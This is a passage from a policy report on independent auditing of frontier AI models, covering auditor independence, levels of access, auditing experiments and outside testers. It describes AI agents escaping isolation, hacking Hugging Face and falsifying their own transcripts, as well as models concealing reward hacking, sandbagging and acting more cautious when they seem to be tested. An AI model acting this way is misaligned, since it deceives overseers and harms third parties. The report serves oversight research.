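| Cooling-off periods | Developer | Developer | Fees, and jobs available after the period ends |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Developers' ability to leave |
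| State assignment | A regulator | A fixed fee or levy on developers | Political pressure and outside business with the developer |
| Unpaid assessment | Often the developer, by granting access | Donors or the assessor | Fear of losing access, and donors' interests |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first three and would also like AI auditing to move away from direct payment. They propose public registers of auditors' financial ties and say that lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit. Disclosure is cheap and could start immediately, but it doesn't reduce L. It only gives readers a reason to be suspicious, and a hospital choosing a chatbot has no obvious way to judge how suspicious to be.

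Limits on the share of revenue an auditor can get from one client are hard for a specialist AI auditor to meet because the market has few clients. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees may raise doubts about the firm's independence. A specialist whose only clients were the six signatories of the White House accord, all paying equal fees, would get 16.7% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold. A large accountancy firm could easily meet the limit because of its other work, but its size also makes it more likely to sell consulting to the developer.

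Strict cooling-off periods could exclude many of the people who understand these models best, because they recently worked for a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting them do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit. This is a reasonable compromise if the lead auditor is competent enough to question the subcontractor's work.

Evaluators have begun writing their own independence rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, has published a standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the results. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his hypothetical example, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times the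 evaluator's salary during the evaluation. California's AB 1405 should prevent registered auditors from accepting such an offer during an audit, but only from 2029.

Some reformers would rely more on competition. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a market of licensed verifiers, in which the government sets safety standards and developers opt in. Licensing would give the state a serious penalty to use against dishonest firms. But competition for developers' approval could make matters worse, since each additional verifier makes it easier to replace a strict one. In Gujarat, certified firms competed until the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing it. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that careful auditors need protection from rivals who undercut them. The White House accord does not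 provide that protection or define independence.

The most developed proposal for taking the choice of auditor away from AI developers is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit and oversee auditing firms. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system, and the clearinghouse would assign their auditors, so an auditor would no longer need to please a developer to get its next job.

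The proposal's weak point is that membership is optional. If a large developer could threaten to leave after a harsh report and take its fees with it, the clearinghouse might start avoiding harsh auditors. Compulsory membership, or long notice periods for leaving, would reduce this risk. The proposal is also in some tension with the memo's warning that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, since a federal clearinghouse would need protection from the same influence. Congress would have to decide how the clearinghouse's leaders are appointed and who can dismiss them.

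Direct assignment by a state regulator is simpler and closer to what worked in Gujarat. A state like Illinois could keep a list of qualified firms, draw one for each developer and set the fee in advance. The developer could still pay, as factories in Gujarat do now, because the harm comes from its power to choose the auditor or withhold the money. The regulator would need to know enough to judge which firms qualify and what a proper audit costs. If it set the fee too low, auditors couldn't afford to do the work, as used to happen in Gujarat.

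A pooled fund could remove the payment problem without a new government body. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one run by an independent non-profit, with defined criteria for who qualifies as an assessor. Pooling the money would achieve much less if each developer still picked its own assessor from the approved list. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. That should work best for ordinary losses, because insurers are usually liable only up to the policy limit and so have less reason to worry about a catastrophe that far exceeds it.

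Working unpaid doesn't make an assessor independent either, because the assessor may still need the developer's permission to test the next model. For a non-profit whose reputation depends on early access to new models, losing that access could hurt more than losing a $2 million contract. Brundage and colleagues warn that depending on developers for access can put assessors under implicit pressure to soften their findings, and Bak-Coleman makes the same criticism of evaluations under AEF-1. He also objects that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

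### The developers' case for choosing

Developers have three serious arguments for continuing to choose their own auditors. The first is security, because an auditor with deep access could leak valuable secrets or let someone steal the model. The second is expertise. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that a developer's own teams know their systems best. The third is timing. Developers want to bring in assessors when testing is most informative, and a slow appointment could delay a release or leave too little time for the audit beforehand.

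Security and expertise are good reasons to restrict who can be on the list, but not to let the developer choose from it. An accreditation body could check a firm's security and technical skills before making it eligible. The developer could also be allowed to reject an auditor for a documented reason, such as ownership by a competitor, if a neutral party agreed that the reason was good enough. Without that neutral review, a developer could use objections to remove strict auditors one at a time.

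A clearinghouse could avoid most delays by assigning an auditor for three years, long before any particular model was ready, so that the auditor already knew the company when a release approached. Urgent work outside the auditor's field would still be difficult, and the developers' argument is stronger there. The Forum describes some outside assessments as a way to add specialist knowledge or extra staff to the developer's own testing. A developer should be free to hire whomever it likes for that, as long as it doesn't present the result as an independent audit.

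Until a neutral appointing body exists, a company can get some of the same protection through its contract with the auditor. Its independent directors could choose the auditor, instead of the executives responsible for the launch. They could offer a non-renewable three-year term with a fixed fee paid in advance, and bar any other business between the two firms during the term and for some time afterwards. Advance payment stops the company from withholding money after a bad report, and the ban on renewal means the auditor doesn't risk losing another term by writing one.

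The auditor would still have a reason to be lenient, since a reputation for leniency might attract other developers. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports under the old system, so a ban on renewal is unlikely to be enough without rechecks. The directors could pay a second firm to repeat a random sample of the tests. They could also commit in advance to publishing its findings, so that the company can't commission several reports and release only the most favorable.

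## Settling what the auditor may see and do

Whoever picks the auditor, the two sides have to agree on what it may see and do. Some problems can't be detected from a model's answers alone. In a November 2026 experiment, detectors that saw only a model's outputs did no better than guessing when they tried to spot answers the developer had swapped. But deep access isn't always worth pressing for, since checking a model for bias against a group of people mostly takes more queries. It makes sense to decide what the audit has to find out before negotiating over access.

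### From the model's answers to its internals

At the lowest level of access, a developer gives the auditor nothing before release. The auditor can then test only the product on sale, so any danger it finds is already on the market. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the product's filters can hide what the model can do, and that request limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

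Black-box access before release lets the auditor send requests and read the answers, without seeing how the model computes them. How much the auditor can learn depends heavily on what else the developer provides. The developer can switch off the filters, or supply a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also share the chain of thought, which is the working a model writes out before its answer. These additions help the auditor tell whether a model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't use it.

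That difference could change a verdict. In the earlier example, Pell found that Heron solved 31 of 200 cyberattack tasks through Larkfield's ordinary service, under the launch limit of 40. Suppose the service's filters had blocked another 15 attempts that would have succeeded. With the filters off, Heron would have solved 46 tasks and exceeded the limit. Pell therefore needed permission to test both the product and the model without the filters, which is what an attacker would have after getting past them.

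Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. An auditor who asks 200 times has an 82% chance of never seeing that answer, but the probabilities can show how close the model came to giving it. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning (further training on the auditor's own data) as grey-box access. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove, which gives a better estimate of the worst case.

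With white-box access, the auditor can see and change all the model's internal computations. For instance, it can look for patterns that accompany lying, or alter them and see how the answers change. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods found dangerous abilities that questioning had missed. The developer can give this access without handing over the weights, by letting the auditor work on its premises or through an interface that returns the internal values. A dishonest auditor could still use those values to reconstruct parts of the model, and even grey-box probabilities can reveal a model's size and design.

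Deep access helps little if the auditor has no time to use it. The EU Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they find mainly the obvious problems. But in a longer audit, the developer may change the model while the auditor is still testing it.

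### Training data, records and staff

An auditor can use the training data to decide what to test. If the developer says it removed material on dangerous viruses, the auditor can check how much got past the filter and test the model hardest on that topic. The auditor could also search the data for benchmark questions, since finding them would explain a suspiciously good score. Developers guard their data because competitors could copy how they selected it. A developer that won't allow searches could still disclose what share of the data covers dangerous subjects.

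Logs show what a model did in actual use, including failures that a fresh test might not reproduce. Records of computing power can expose that the company trained another model and didn't mention it, which no test of a model would reveal.

Internal test reports let an auditor see whether the company published only its best results. A developer that gives the least access may offer only a statement about its results. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, and METR had to take that on trust. With the full reports, an auditor could repeat a sample of the tests.

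Interviews reveal whether people follow the written procedures. A release checklist may require the safety team's approval, but an engineer may mention that the approval came two days after the launch. Access to the model would not uncover that. But without access to the model, an auditor who reads every company document still won't know whether the model can help build a weapon.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

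Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). For each level, they state how confident an auditor can be and what the auditor could still have missed. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
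| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; internal documents; interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
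| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. At AAL-1 it accepts most of the company's statements. At AAL-2 it reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one in use. At AAL-3 it watches major decisions as they happen. At AAL-4 it assumes that the company may be cheating, an approach borrowed from arms control. This level could suit an agreement between the United States and China.

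Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought the top two levels might be ready during 2027, but only with heavy investment.

The levels are useful shorthand in a contract, although real audits won't always fit them. Pell's two weeks with one version of Heron would fall short of AAL-1. An Illinois auditor might read the documents that AAL-2 requires without using the model. Accenture's employee-level access at Anthropic sounds like AAL-3, but that level also requires several auditors and a strict separation between auditing and consulting. A buyer who hears that an audit reached a certain level should still ask for a list of what the auditor saw.

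### Measuring what access is worth

The levels rest mostly on expert judgement. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho instead measured how well simulated audits worked with different resources. A small neural network, called a probe, stood in for the auditor. The researchers varied how far into the target model the probe could access, how many queries it got, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. They used the number of parameters as their measure of computing power.

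The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the gap is 0.10. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Except with small probes, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs. An auditor checking a hiring tool for bias should ask for more queries before asking for access to the internals.

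The second task was to catch a developer cheating. The auditor sends a query, and the developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flips but looks about as confident. The researchers scored this task and the next one by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't measure how many honest answers an auditor would wrongly flag, because that depends on how suspicious an answer must look before the auditor flags it.

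A probe given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all query counts and probe sizes, adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the result by 0.08, and adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. That is better than chance but far too weak to support an accusation. The developer in this test passed on genuine internal values, but for the wrong input. A developer that could fake those values convincingly would be harder to catch.

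The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The researchers trained the probe on transcripts labeled "honest" or "lie", then tested it on new ones.

| Transcripts to learn from | Internal layers visible | Kind of lie in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
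| 3,000 | None | Same as in training | 0.90 |
| 100 | One | Same as in training | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One | Same as in training | 0.98 |
| 3,000 | All those tested | New | 0.67 |

Access to one internal layer therefore raised scores slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts did. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, on average. A developer that refuses to reveal any internals could instead offer a large set of labelled transcripts, and the auditor would score only slightly lower. But how well this works depends on the model. With the reply text alone, scores ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma.

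The lower score, 0.67, is probably more realistic for real audits, because an auditor looking for deception that nobody planted would also be testing for kinds of lies the probes weren't trained on. The new lies included a model denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and a model changing its answer under similar pressure. On the second kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral fell to 0.49 and 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Extra training transcripts usually made the results on new lies slightly worse. Goyal, Cen and Ho suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effect of being told to lie.

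More computing power helped little with lie detection, where a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. An auditor may still need a large computing budget, because the experiment varied only the size of the probe, which never exceeded 30,000 parameters in this task. It didn't measure the computing power needed to run a large model thousands of times.

### Searching for a hidden objective

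In those experiments, researchers chose what the probe would look for. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether human auditors could find a problem without being told what it was. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the automated judge that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three succeeded. Those three used the model's weights and training data to find the hidden objective, while the team that failed could only query the model. Other researchers later released an open copy, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and black-box questioning failed to reveal its objective too.

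The game covered one model and four teams, and it can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. Human auditors also can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger version with an AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They made 56 variants of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained every variant not to confess. The investigator audited each variant 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses.

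With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. White-box tools did worse overall. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest variants but lowered it on the most resistant ones. One, which altered the target's internals to make it more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they didn't have.

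These results don't overturn those of the 2025 game. The new investigator never saw any training data, and that data may be what helped the earlier teams. A more capable investigator might also have made better use of the internals. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and a developer would presumably welcome a finding that auditors don't need its models' internals. The researchers released the models and code, so others can check the results. An ordinary chat window doesn't offer the plain-text method, so an auditor who wants to use it on a closed model should have the contract guarantee access to it.

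Deeper access helped little in a third game, about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Jordan and Joseph report in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the auditors classified only one of five models correctly by questioning them and using lie-detecting probes. After they were allowed to fine-tune the models, they got two right. The auditors plainly lost, but five models are too few to measure how much fine-tuning helped.

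### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks got around the barriers meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

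Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that amount would pay for an entire AAL-1 audit.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or concealed anything, and whether the test itself had contributed. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about the test. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' earlier use of unauthorised ways to communicate, which began in May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after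 13 July. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and the planned repairs, so customers could not learn from the investigation whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and closed to its own researchers too, so they couldn't test whether the model would do the same again.

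OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR's main protection was a statement on the first page about whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions without the report disclosing it. According to that statement, OpenAI had not. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by the conclusions.

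Despite these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, and they traced roughly 95% of the activity to one internal research model. They could be fairly confident because they had checked whether their evidence was complete. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They looked for the agents that had written a random sample of messages, and most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

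OpenAI then shared a much fuller set. The investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the message-board activity. They learned only on this third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the report would have missed this. The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, and OpenAI at first chose to go ahead without it. Similar contracts should give the auditor the right to check completeness and to get any extra data the check shows is needed, rather than leave this to the developer's discretion.

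Another weakness was that many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. Even complete records may not be enough. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people with AI help scored an AUROC of only 0.588 at spotting planted sabotage, and the best AI scored 0.743.

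OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account and didn't check its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. For the questions OpenAI had kept out of METR's scope, readers still relied on OpenAI and advisers it had engaged.

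No law obliged OpenAI to invite anyone. Goyal, Cen and Ho note that the incident didn't trigger California's reporting rules, which cover a narrow set of harms. METR was right to welcome the access, and it would be a shame if criticism of the terms led the next developer to refuse access. But a standing contract, signed before any incident, could fix the worst terms. It could limit redactions to trade secrets and security details, with a neutral party to settle disputes, and let the auditor extend the dates under review if evidence points to events outside them. Brundage and colleagues would add a rule from financial auditing that if a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion.

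### A few insiders or many outsiders

Developers tend to give access this deep to only a few auditors. Suppose an embedded auditor, working inside the company, has an 80% chance of finding a particular flaw, and an outsider with black-box access has a 10% chance. If 16 outsiders work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 81%, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81. But if the flaw is invisible from outside, as the swapped answers were, no number of outsiders will find it. Outsiders who all use the same benchmark will also tend to miss the same flaws, so adding more of them helps only if they try different things.

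The same arithmetic explains why developers won't give everyone deep access. If each person with access had a 0.5% chance per year of leaking something valuable, the yearly risk of a leak would be about 2.5% with five people and about 63% with 200. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage much of this risk with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms and records of who opened which file. Secure hardware may eventually help too, by letting an auditor test a model while each side keeps its material hidden from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials have so far covered only small systems that aren't in commercial use.

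Insiders have weaknesses that better access can't fix. They depend on the company's goodwill, they may come to share its assumptions, and it may control what they publish. If an embedded team overlooks something, hardly anyone else could notice. Outsiders can contradict one another in public. The *AuditBench* results also suggest that auditors can find a lot by varying their questions, even without seeing a model's internals.

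A developer could reasonably use both. A small embedded team would do the work that requires inside access, such as reading logs, checking for undisclosed training runs and confirming that the company's answers come from the model it claims to be running. A much larger group would get black-box access with generous query limits, and the embedded team could confirm that this group was testing the version customers use. The developer would have to let the larger group publish without seeking approval, because otherwise the developer would control what both groups could say.

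## Letting in auditors the developer has not hired

Anyone with a customer account can test a closed model, but the developer can close the account, and its terms of service often forbid the tests an auditor most wants to run. By December 2026 some developers had promised not to punish good-faith testers. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the strongest covers only testers the developer has accepted. Outsiders are still worth letting in, because a developer can't easily hide what they find. How much they add depends on who collects their reports and what that person does when the reports disagree.

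### How outsiders test a model

Auditors the developer has not hired mostly send a model requests and study its answers. To check Heron, Larkfield's invented model, for bias in hiring, a researcher could send it 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. Diakopoulos describes other methods, including setting up fake accounts that imitate particular kinds of user and asking real users to donate records of what a system showed them. He considers donated records better evidence than results from fake accounts. They could show, for instance, that a chatbot grows more flattering over weeks of conversation, which a one-off test would miss.

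Outsiders also choose what to test. A suicide-prevention charity could use ordinary accounts to test Heron's effect on users in distress, which Larkfield's audit left out. CDT warns that a badly designed assessment scheme could neglect the harms that most affect people, and outside testing is one way to find those harms.

Some outsiders also have knowledge that auditing firms lack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites outside researchers who found weaknesses in how models handle languages with little written training material. A firm of 20 people may not employ anyone who speaks those languages.

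### What gets in their way

Terms of service usually forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, which testers have to attempt. The terms mainly deter honest people, because criminals ignore them. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) says that none of the seven major developers reviewed offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Several of them had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage such testing.

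Developers enforce the terms by suspending accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if a user's deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

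A researcher whose account is suspended can't use it for other work either, so some choose subjects less likely to get them suspended. Others wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a riskier one. The evidence comes from informal discussions that Longpre and colleagues had with each other and with people they know, so it can't show how common suspensions are. It also leaves out researchers who were too worried to start.

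Two American laws add to the worry. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who access its computers without authorisation, and a developer might argue that getting around a model's safeguards counts as unauthorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption from Section 1201 and lost in 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register of Copyrights thought the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their platforms and not from the DMCA.

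The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the decision a partial win because it clarified that common testing techniques don't violate Section 1201. That seems right, but it also means an exemption wouldn't have helped much, and an exemption couldn't have restored a suspended account.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the first comments on proposals for new exemptions. The Register also intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, so the exemption for good-faith security research should survive until 2030. That exemption probably covers someone looking for a security hole in a chatbot's software, but testing whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers might not count as "security research".

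Outsiders who find a flaw may have nowhere useful to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and 33 others, addresses this problem. In her summary of the paper, Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, says many researchers either don't report flaws or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may well work on others, so telling only one company can leave the rest exposed.

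The newest obstacle is that outsiders can't reach some of the most dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI and Google limited their models' advanced hacking abilities to users they had vetted, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for security researchers. Neither had published its selection criteria. Keeping such tools from the general public is sensible, but independent researchers can't prepare an application without knowing the criteria.

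### The proposed protections and who has adopted them

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises, which they call safe harbours. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer agrees not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow set rules for reporting flaws. Protection depends on what researchers did, so calling yourself a researcher doesn't excuse a crime. The developer also can't be the only judge of good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved the sole right to judge it, which left researchers with little they could rely on. Even a well-written promise can't bind a prosecutor, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test.

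Under a technical safe harbour, the developer agrees not to suspend researchers' accounts. But researchers and criminals may send identical requests. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, give them marked accounts and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the developer could suspend an account first, then give reasons and offer a quick appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. Vetting seems better for subjects like biological weapons. Appeals would suit most other work, such as asking a chatbot about job applicants, because few people will apply for permission to do it.

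Coordinated flaw disclosure would solve the reporting problem. A researcher would fill in a standard form giving the model's version, the requests used and how often the flaw appeared. A central body would pass the report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. The developers would have a fixed time to respond before the researcher published the findings. Software companies have used a similar system for years, and HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, supports extending it to AI.

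Outsiders need usage data to answer some questions, such as how often real users receive dangerous advice, because querying the model isn't enough. If the American laws described earlier give access rights at all, they give them only to auditors the developer has hired. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but this covers a chatbot only if it counts as one of those services. Conversations donated by users can fill part of the gap, although the people who volunteer them may not be typical users.

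| Protection | What existed by December 2026 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits | Voluntary company promises; the EU Code, for accepted evaluators | A US or UK law protecting AI safety testing in general |
| No suspensions | The EU Code, for accepted evaluators | Independent appeals for everybody else |
| Flaw reporting | Separate programmes run by individual companies | A shared channel that alerts every affected developer |
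| Rights to data | EU rules for the largest platforms and search engines | A general right to data from AI developers |

The strongest of these protections is in the EU Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign may not retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models after release and publish the results. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use findings as a threat. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Evaluators must apply for access. The developer must publish its selection criteria but decides who meets them, and the Code does not protect outsiders who are turned down.

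In the United States, progress has come mostly from companies. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic safety research after reading a draft of a proposal by Longpre and colleagues, who thought the scope remained unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour that any company can adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that participants promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if somebody else does. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. For example, Anthropic's policy asks researchers not to reveal a security flaw without notice from the company, though Anthropic says it only wants to coordinate the timing.

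In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme that pays for reports of safety problems as well as security holes. It covers problems such as hidden text on a website that hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak the user's data. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for the most serious ones. An outsider who finds a jailbreak that produces abusive messages may therefore not be paid. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post, complains that nobody outside can see which reports OpenAI has accepted or why. OpenAI could address this with little effort by publishing the number of reports it rejects and its reasons.

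Legislators have done less. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Mark Warner, is meant to improve how the country tracks AI safety and security incidents, but it has not passed and, like the House draft, will lapse in January. In Britain, researchers had hoped for a legal defence to charges under the Computer Misuse Act, but an adviser to the government told The Record that the official proposal was "much narrower". A separate amendment would only require ministers to report on whether such a defence is needed, and a House of Lords committee had not reached it by early September. Latvia was consulting over the summer on a safe harbour for security researchers, according to *Policy Pulse*.

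### Two findings from 2026

In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that leading AI models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. According to Krywko, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length. The differences were small on average. But a developer's own testers work at an AI lab, and in effect so does an embedded auditor, so the models could look slightly safer in their tests than they are for the public.

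No one has fixed this so far, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't know how. The user's identity sometimes appeared in older models' written reasoning, but it no longer does in newer models, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't seem to recognise a test. Steinhardt doubts that reading random conversations would reveal new problems before they cause harm. Both could be right, since samples of ordinary use would at least show whether test results were typical.

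The second finding came from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. Anthropic's Mythos model had flagged five security holes in curl, but *Policy Pulse* reports that only one held up when Stenberg reviewed them. Few auditing firms could have checked them as well as he could. Anthropic has since given $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports other free software, to help it handle the large number of AI-generated reports.

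*Policy Pulse* treats the result as an 80% error rate, but five reports are too few to estimate how often the model is wrong. Even if half of Mythos's reports were valid, a batch of five would contain one valid report or none about 19% of the time. Stenberg's review is still a good reason to check the model's claims.

Neither case shows an outsider doing better than a contracted auditor at the same task. That would be hard to show because contracted auditors often can't publish their findings. When an outsider reports a flaw, the public usually can't tell whether the developer's auditors missed it or reported it and the developer kept quiet.

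### Who combines the reports

Suppose Heron has a dangerous flaw, and five auditors test it independently. Each has a 40% chance of finding the flaw. If Heron had no such flaw, each would have a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. The table shows how much the overall result depends on the rule for combining their reports.

| Rule | Chance that a real flaw comes out | Chance of a false alarm on a sound model |
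|---|---|---|
| One auditor, acting alone | 40% | 5% |
| Any one finding counts | 92% | 23% |
| Two auditors must agree | 66% | 2% |
| A majority must agree | 32% | 0.1% |
| The developer publishes whichever report it likes | 1% | Almost 0% |

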